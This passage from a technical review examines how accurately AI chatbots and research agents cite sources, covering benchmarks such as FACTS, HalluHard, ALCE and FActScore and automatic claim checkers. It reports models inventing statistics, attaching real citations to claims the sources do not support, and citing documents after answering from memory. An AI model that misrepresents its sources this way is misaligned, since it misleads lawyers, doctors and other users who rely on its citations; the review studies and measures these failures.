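Search failures account for 71.5% of the errors, and mistakes in handling the evidence for about 19%. These categories aren't fully separate, because a chatbot's model writes its own queries and picks among the results, so a better model could also reduce the search failures. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Some answers in the second row may be defensible, since a related source can give a different figure for a different period or group.

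The test also made reading easy, because each question asked for one detail and offered five options. Without search, models got 51–61% right, far above the 20% expected from random guessing, so background knowledge and the options must have helped a lot. When the researchers removed the options on one day in April, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%.

Accuracy also depends on which pages are available in a language. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Professionals whose sources are paywalled or in a poorly indexed language can expect similar problems.

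The FACTS tests measure searching and reading separately. In the grounding test, the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must write a long answer using nothing else. In the search test, it must find short answers on the web. In a third test, it must answer short questions from memory. The figures below, from December 2025, are percentages of answers that automatic judges accepted, and most have a margin of about two points.

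| Model | From memory | From a supplied document | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 36.2 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 62.1 | 73.2 |

The columns use different questions, so a model that scores 69 in one and 84 in another isn't necessarily worse at reading than at searching. The rankings within each column are more informative. OpenAI's o3 came within three points of GPT-5 at search but scored only about half as well at grounding, which requires answers to stay within a document. Google's newer model scored 20 points higher than its predecessor at search but five points lower at grounding. A buyer who tests only one of these skills can easily choose the wrong model for the other.

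Much of the ten-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the search questions comes from abstention. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 16.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4%, but they were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted (88.2% and 87.6%). For a lawyer or doctor, a refusal usually does less harm than a wrong answer, and by that standard the gap mostly disappears.

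In the due-diligence study, Martinon and colleagues loaded 300 documents from an IT consulting firm into Alban and asked it 121 questions in French. They generated 20 answers to each question because the same question could produce different answers. Human annotators checked a sample of about 140 sentences on each of three subjects. Between 12% and 20% of the sentences contained something that did not follow from the sources they cited. These sentences were spread over nearly all the answers, so a user couldn't avoid them by discarding a few answers.

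Alban reproduced its source identifiers correctly in 99% of cases, so almost all its sources were real passages from the collection. A better search might have found better passages, but the unsupported sentences were still errors because the model could have left them out. GPT-4 is an old model, and the sampling error is about seven points, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. Repeating the measurement on a current system would be easy.

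### HalluHard: long answers with required citations

Each question in the news study called for a single fact. Professionals more often ask open questions and receive several paragraphs, in which each sentence may need its own source. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming.

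The legal questions came mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools, and 50 more were based on California bar exams. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, and the medical questions from published guidelines. Half of the papers had 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. Each conversation had three turns, with another model playing the user and asking a follow-up question after each of the first two replies. Each question in law, research and medicine came with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

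An automatic judge, built on a small version of GPT-5, then checked the claims:

1. It extracted claims that had both a citation and a statement about what the source says.
2. It searched the web for up to five rounds, stopping when it had enough evidence.
3. It downloaded the full text of the most promising results, including PDFs, and selected the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
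4. It decided whether the cited source exists as described, and whether the source supports the claim. If it couldn't decide, another model with its own web search took over.

A claim counted as a hallucination if it failed either test in the last step. Even a legal citation with the right case name but the wrong year failed the first test, and a description that the source only partly supported failed the second. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge checked the whole reply for packages, imports or functions that don't exist.

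Reading the full text catches errors that a lookup would miss. One model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labeling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content decisions. The students had matched each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content decisions. SAFE, an earlier checker that uses only the snippets on a search results page, matched the agreed content labels 81.8% of the time. The judge is accurate enough to measure large differences between models, but differences of a few points may come from its own errors. These labels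 also don't show how it performs on law or medicine.

The table gives hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced them.

| Model | Research | Medicine | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 85.6% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
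| Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 29.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3% | 74.0% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 52.6% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5, and nearly all of the reduction came from research and medicine. The rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking on law and Opus 4.5 on programming rose slightly with search, but by no more than chance could produce in samples of this size. The averages combine two units, since the programming figures are shares of whole replies and the others are shares of claims.

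These rates are far higher than a typical user would see. Fan and colleagues chose subjects that few web pages cover and required detailed, cited answers, because easier tests no longer separate the best models. For example, GPT-5 Thinking with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers may be wrong. To limit the cost, the researchers used only 100 opening questions in each of the three cited subjects and judged five randomly chosen claims from each reply. That gives at most 1,500 claims per model and subject, which is enough for a stable average but doesn't show how many replies were free of error.

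For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately.

| Model | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models got at least 93% of their references right, but about half of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims still contained unsupported statements. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model could find a paper's title and abstract, cite the paper correctly, and then fill in the details from memory. This problem helps explain why the news study, which used short web articles, found so little misreading.

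Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT cited more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think likely explains the difference in content failures. An encyclopedia page is easier to open and summarize accurately, but a researcher or doctor may need the original study. A low rate of unsupported claims is therefore less impressive if it comes from citing easier sources.

Long conversations add another source of error, because the model receives its own earlier replies, including any mistakes, along with each new question. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn. Depending on the model, between about 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first reply to a research question reappeared later. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier mistakes from the model's input.

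The two tables also show how much an existence check would miss. For Opus 4.5 with search, 29.6% of research claims failed in some way and 7.0% had a bad reference, so 22.6% cited a correctly described source that did not support them, or about 24% of the claims with good references. The corresponding share for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search is about 49%.

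## Citations, and whether the cited source supports the claim

In the HalluHard test, models with web search cited many real sources that did not support the claims attached to them. Finding this kind of error requires comparing the claim with the source by an exact standard, because two careful readers can disagree about whether a paragraph supports a sentence.

### A definition of support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard that later studies of citations have built on. They call a statement *s* "attributable to identified sources" if it meets two conditions:

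1. The system supplies some source text *P* along with the statement.
2. A typical reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*."

A statement has to make sense on its own before an evaluator can check it against the cited source. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies, "He was 25 years old." The evaluator expands the reply to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" and tests that sentence. A Wikipedia paragraph with his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports it, even though the paragraph doesn't state his age at the time. The evaluator also has to specify the date of the statement, because whether "Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true depends on when it is said.

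The standard allows some reasoning but doesn't specify how much. In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a source gives the running times of three films, and the statement gives 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. A reader has to add the three times and know that these films make up the trilogy. Evaluators who expect different amounts of background knowledge will give different verdicts.

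Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded the source's accuracy from their test, so the invented *Marlow* opinion would pass as a source for the 30-day deadline even if the judge had misremembered the statute.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this idea into two scores for a whole answer. Their benchmark, ALCE, defines them as follows:

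- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their cited passages, read together. A sentence with no citation scores zero.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that do some work. A citation scores zero if its sentence lacks full support. It also scores zero if it is irrelevant, which means that the passage does not support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage.

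In an invented example, an answer about rental deposits draws on four passages. Passage A is a statute that gives landlords of homes 14 days to return a deposit. Passage B explains how to photograph a flat before moving out. Under passage C, a landlord who misses the deadline owes twice the deposit. Under passage D, a tenant who sues for a deposit and wins recovers legal fees.

| Sentence in the answer | Cites | Fully supported? | Score of each citation |
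|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord must return a home tenant's deposit within 14 days. | A, B | Yes, by A alone | A: 1, B: 0 |
| A late landlord owes twice the deposit, plus legal fees if the tenant sues and wins. | C, D | Yes, by C and D together | C: 1, D: 1 |
| The same deadline applies to shops and offices. | A | No | A: 0 |
| Most disputes end without a lawsuit. | None | No | – |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations score 1, so citation precision is 60%. The last sentence may well be true, but readers can't check it from the answer.

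The precision rule is known to ignore some partial support. If passage D covered both the penalty and the legal fees, passage C would count as irrelevant, because C supports only half the sentence and D would support all of it alone. A human rater would probably give C some credit. ALCE uses a language model to judge whether passages support a sentence, and its judgments matched those of human raters 85.1% of the time for recall but only 77.6% for precision.

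A useless answer can also easily score well on both measures. A program that copies the first passage it finds and cites that passage gets almost perfect marks, so ALCE scores correctness and fluency separately.

Later papers use the terms "citation recall" and "citation precision" for different measures. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) defines citation recall as the share of the correct sources that an answer cites, whether or not they support its claims. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a citation passes the precision test even if the source supports only some of the statement's key points. *Thomson* (2026) gives half credit for partial support, and it credits a repeated claim that is cited only at its first mention.

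### How a model produces a citation

A model without documents can only cite from memory, which is how most invented references arise. Developers can improve on this in three ways.

When a model cites sources as it writes, the program numbers the retrieved passages and instructs the model to put the right number after each sentence. The model predicts this number like any other token, so it can be wrong. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions in the ALCE benchmark, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 73.6%.

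**Citing afterwards.** The model answers without documents, and a search program then attaches the closest passage to each sentence. Citation recall on the same questions fell to 26.7%, although the answers were nearly as accurate. Gao and colleagues found that the model often wrote correct sentences that did not resemble any retrieved passage, so the program had nothing suitable to attach.

Another experiment involved generating four answers to each question and keeping the one with the best automatic recall score. On the sample that people also rated, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points and the human score by 4.6. Choosing answers by a checker's score favors answers that the checker mistakenly scored too high, as well as better answers.

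**Copying by software.** Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature that developers can switch on in Claude, and guarantees that every citation the feature produces points to a real place in the supplied documents. The software splits each document into sentences and gives them to the model with the question. The model's answer refers to particular sentences, and the software copies their text from the original. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with an earlier name for the idea, "deterministic quoting".

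Under this arrangement, the model can't invent or misquote a passage from the supplied documents, but the passage may not support the claim. The model can cite an accurately copied rule about commercial leases for a claim about homes. It can also leave out a citation. In an example about extracting fields from a document, Anthropic advises developers to check that each field has a citation, because the software doesn't guarantee one.

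OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) used commercial search engines and human raters to train models to answer with supporting references. Self-RAG (2023) trained a model to decide when to search and to evaluate its own output. Current products have mostly adopted these ideas.

### Correct citations that the model did not use

A model can write that Berlin is the capital of Germany from its training alone, then cite any supplied document that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to write it. When a document states that Berlin is the capital, a faithful citation to it looks the same as a post-rationalized one.

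For a single claim, it may not matter much whether the model took its answer from the cited source or from memory, since a lawyer who opens a correct citation finds good authority either way. But it matters when the law changes. If the model answers from memory, it can still give the old deadline after the publisher has replaced the old statute in the collection, and cite the new statute for it.

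To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", from an answer by the model Command R+ and added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase. They then asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

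Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added a control by also counting citations when nothing had been planted. This undermines the 55% figure, because a passage that the model already cites elsewhere in the answer counts as cited even without a planted phrase. The control does not affect the 57% figure, but Khan and Bhuyan got much lower rates with a different model and stricter scoring. The small model Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation to the doctored passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one set based on web pages. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead.

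Other developers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, but these agents were no more faithful. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more.

The planted phrase shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by changing a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking again. If a model still gave the original date, it had used its memory rather than the passages. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of those claims still carried a citation, even though every available passage now gave a different date.

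These rates depend on how implausible the new date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the date was moved by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave a more useful answer that included both the date in the passage and the date from memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

Abbas and colleagues also found that small models trained to detect support could not distinguish between claims made from memory and claims based on the passages. They argue that this problem is inherent in checking for support, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but in this experiment the cited passages contradicted the claims from memory, and a careful reader would have noticed. The result is therefore also evidence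 that those particular checkers were weak.

Another approach is to remove parts of the supplied text and see what changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the text into sentences, delete random sets of them, and record the probability *p* that the model would write the same statement each time. They then fit a simple equation:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

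*v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much that sentence contributed. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to analyze a text of 98 sentences.

This method can explain an error that a support check only detects. If a model misreads a statute, a support check finds no passage that backs the claim, while the weights show which sentence the model misread. The method is worse at identifying answers that the model gave from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured the effect of removing one passage at a time and found that it only weakly distinguished these answers from those based on the passages, with scores of 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

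### Fourteen models that write research reports

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026), by researchers at the accounting firm PwC, is the largest comparison of how well commercial models' citations support their claims. It tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations, on 130 queries from two existing benchmarks. A program extracted each sentence with its citation, checked whether the link worked, and downloaded the cited page. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it.

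| Model | Queries with a validly cited report | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
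| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

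For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the sentences. A reader who checks only that a linked page is on the right subject will miss most of the failures. Some newer versions scored lower than older ones, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling 23 points below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 falling 11 points below GPT-5.2.

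Onweller and colleagues then varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table gives the share of sentences with supported facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

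The average fall is 42 percentage points, although at every setting at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models get worse at matching facts to their source pages as the material grows. They give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures, so the sudden drop for GPT-5.4 at 150 calls may be partly due to chance. The overall decline is less likely to be due to chance because it appears in both models.

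Two features of the method probably lower the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. If a four-sentence paragraph has one citation at the end and the source supports only the last sentence, the score is 25%, even if the citation was meant only for that sentence. This puts models that cite once per paragraph at a disadvantage to models that cite every sentence. The paper also describes no step that removes transitions or the model's own conclusions, which may not need a source.

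The program also tests each citation separately. In the deposit example, passages C and D together support the second sentence, and ALCE gives both citations full marks. Under Onweller and colleagues' rule, both would fail, because neither passage supports the whole sentence on its own. If reports based on more searching contain more sentences that combine sources, this rule could explain part of the decline.

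A sentence fails if the judge finds its facts contradicted, absent or uncertain. The paper calls the result "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the cited page supports the sentence, and many failed sentences may be true. For the relevance test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't specify whether the same limit applied to the factual test. If so, a fact from the end of a long document would have counted as unsupported. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, but didn't name the judge model or report how often it was right.

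Other studies report very different rates of unsupported claims. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. In that study, 50–90% of whole responses from seven models were not fully supported, so the rate depends heavily on whether statements or whole responses are counted.

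Automatic checkers can also be too strict. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, compared a checker with human coders. In 16 of their 19 disagreements, the humans accepted a statement that the checker had rejected. When a cited page could not be opened and the others gave no support, the audit put the statement in a separate category instead of counting it as a failure.

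Together, these results make 39–77% a poor estimate of how often commercial models cite properly. The gap between how often cited sources are relevant and how often they support the claim is too large for the scoring rules to explain easily, and HalluHard found a similar gap with a different method.

One cause of unsupported citations is that models are often given only part of each source. Chaganti had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write cited briefs from research papers and varied how much of each paper it was given. When the excerpts grew from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58%. With the longer excerpts, replacing search results with the papers that human authors had cited didn't change this share, but it did improve which papers the briefs cited.

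### Tracing an unsupported claim to its origin

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarizes pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A claim can lose its source at each step. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) traced these losses in three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

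The method compares each agent's output only with the material that agent received. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, sorts the faulty sentences into four kinds:

- **Hallucination:** nothing in the agent's input fully supports the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the input supports the sentence, but the part that does so had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, and the agent dropped it.
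- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

For each unsupported sentence in the final report, the program first tests the orchestrator. If the orchestrator handled its input correctly, the program tests the agent that supplied that input, and continues backward until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 31% of all the errors in its final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, in which the system had material for the claim but failed to pass on the source properly. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model throughout, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source that did not contain it.

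The 84.7% figure probably overstates the orchestrator's responsibility. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Some of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report. The method may miss others because it stops searching at the first error it finds. If the researcher fabricates a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The automatic labels also matched human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

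The most reliable material in AI-Q was text that the searcher had copied from a single page, with errors in 3.8% of samples. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator these extracts in place of the researcher's notes. Citation recall on 50 tasks rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. Neither change noticeably affected report quality. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so the five-point gain is promising but uncertain.

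### Results on newer models

*Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026) asked models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. The quotes from Claude Opus 5 fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When a judge model added evidence from the sections that Claude had read but not quoted, the figure rose to 85.1%. With the same added evidence, GPT-5.4 exceeded 92.5%. As in AI-Q, much of the missing support was in material the model had already read, but a doctor checking the answer would still have to find it.

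*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra, in November 2026. The models searched for earlier work on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. They claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or came within one key element of doing so, and 34 of those claims were wrong. This is not a general error rate, because all the questions were new and few earlier papers could have come close to answering them.

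When Zyskind asked the models to check the cited papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. On a larger set of questions adapted from published papers, three of the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The models could detect most of their overstatements, but only when checking the source was a separate task.

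## Automatic checkers that test each claim against evidence

Automatic claim checkers separate checking from writing: one program writes the answer, and another compares each claim in it with evidence.

### One answer, checked step by step

Suppose a chatbot gives a tenant this answer about an invented law:

> Under the Tenancy Act, a landlord must return the deposit within 14 days, unless the tenant owes rent. A landlord who misses the deadline owes the tenant twice the deposit. Most landlords pay on time.

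A typical checker takes five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. Here each sentence makes one. The instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025) forbid the model to correct factual errors at this stage, since a corrected claim would pass a test that the original should fail.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. The second sentence becomes "Under the Tenancy Act, a landlord who returns a deposit late owes the tenant twice the deposit."
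3. A search program looks for evidence in a supplied document, a collection or the web.
4. A judge model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent.
5. The program turns the verdicts into a score, or a model revises the answer.

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, unless the tenant owes rent | Section 12 gives 14 days, but lets a landlord wait until the tenant has paid any rent due | Supported |
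| A late landlord owes twice the deposit | Section 13 sets the penalty at one and a half times the deposit | Contradicted |
| Most landlords pay on time | Nothing relevant | Silent |

Evidence supports one of the three claims, so the answer scores 33%. A reviser would change "twice" to "one and a half times" and delete the last sentence or mark it as unverified.

Many checkers use the label "not supported" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that it doesn't address, so readers can't tell a wrong claim from an unverified one. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge to make finer distinctions. The judge may give a verdict of partial support, and must not count a source that the program failed to obtain as a contradiction. It must also assess separately whether the original citation supports the claim and whether any other evidence does.

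### FActScore and SAFE

The standard score for this procedure comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. For an answer *y* and a chosen knowledge source *C*:

f(*y*) = number of claims in *y* that *C* supports ÷ number of claims in *y*

A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over only the questions it answers, so it can raise its score by declining the hard ones.

Human annotators checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia and found that it supported, on average, 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one verdict per sentence would have been too coarse. Because the work cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version.

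The formula gives every claim the same weight, which makes the score easy to inflate. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times can earn a perfect score. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily passed 80%. Their remedy drops any claim that another claim already implies, then weights the rest by how surprising they are:

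weight = −log P(claim | trivial facts, such as "this person exists")

A claim that follows from the trivial facts has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It sends several queries for each claim and judges the claim from the snippets on the results pages. It also penalizes short answers. If *S* claims have support, *N* do not, and a reader wants about *K* facts:

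precision = *S* ÷ (*S* + *N*)

recall = the smaller of *S* ÷ *K* and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with 10 supported claims and no errors has a precision of 1. If *K* is 40, its recall is 0.25 and its F1@K is 0.4. Trivial claims still count towards *K*, so F1@K doesn't prevent padding.

The snippets were a more serious weakness. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, on 621 claims from AI-written research reports, and SAFE judged 55.9% of them correctly. About 60% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been more accurate. SAFE wrongly flagged 59% of the supported claims, because the evidence for a technical claim is often scattered through a paper and no snippet contains it.

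Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, retrieves whole documents and generates follow-up questions about each one. Its accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The comparison favors it somewhat, because experts had revised the test's labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's verdicts. The checker is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, and a research report can contain hundreds of claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

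### Small trained checkers and large judge models

When the evidence is already in hand, a much cheaper program can do the comparison. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained a model with 770 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to do nothing else. They needed training examples that a model couldn't solve by matching words, so they had GPT-4 make them:

1. Take a claim and split it into single facts.
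2. For each fact, write two sentences that establish it only when read together.
3. Write a document containing all the sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. Write another version with one sentence missing. This version usually doesn't.

The two documents look almost identical, so the model has to learn to check every part of the claim. About 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset were enough to train it.

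To test it, Tang and colleagues combined ten sets of human-labeled claims into a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, scored by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

Guessing gives 50%. MiniCheck reached 74.7% and GPT-4 75.3%. Running the 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Large models lead by more in later comparisons. These comparisons use macro F1, which also gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. The rows come from different tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

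| Comparison | Small checkers | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers* | MiniCheck 7B: 81.2; ClearCheck 8B: 83.8 | o1, shown nine worked examples: 88.7 |
| *InFi-Check* (2026) | MiniCheck: 81.4 | GPT-5: 85.9 |

Small checkers still cost far less to run than large general models. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that 1,200 checks cost $0.10 with its own 8-billion-parameter checker, $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $140.60 with o1. At that price, a company that checks every sentence of every answer may reasonably accept average accuracy a few points lower, but the difference is larger on some benchmarks. On CoverBench, whose claims need complex reasoning over material such as financial tables, Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 75.1. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that MiniCheck 7B was right on only 58.6% of claims in a finance benchmark.

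Progress on LLM-AggreFact has been slow. *GauntletScore* (November 2026) reported an average of 79.5%, level with the best published checker, the 27-billion-parameter nimble-v4-max. Both scored about 60% on the part built from experts' questions, where GPT-4 had scored 59% in 2024. Faults in the human labels probably explain some of the slow progress.

### Revising the answer

A checker can also correct the errors it finds. RARR, which Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates questions about a finished answer, searches the web for each one, and asks a model whether the results disagree with the text. If they do, a second model edits the passage. RARR aims for small edits and discards large ones, because the second model could otherwise make the answer fully supported by replacing all of it with a quotation.

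Chain-of-Verification, from Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues in 2023, uses no outside source in its basic form. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and then revises the draft. In the more careful version, the model answers each question without seeing the draft, so it can't copy its earlier mistake. If a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" may well get the right answer, Chicago. The method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer to the narrow question.

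Automatic revision can also introduce errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that a checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, about the level of the best systems on LLM-AggreFact. It would flag 40 wrong claims and 190 correct ones. A reviser that rewrote every flagged claim would alter almost five correct claims for each wrong one. Ordinary claims are probably easier to judge than the benchmark's, but when few claims are wrong, even a modest false positive rate leads to many unnecessary rewrites.

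### Checking by repetition

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, looks for errors without any evidence. It asks the model the same question *N* more times, with some randomness, and compares each claim in the original answer with the new ones. In one version, a judge model decides whether each new answer supports the claim:

inconsistency = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) ÷ *N*

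Here *x* is 0 if the new answer supports the claim, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the judge can't tell. A high score suggests that the model was guessing. This method catches errors like the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

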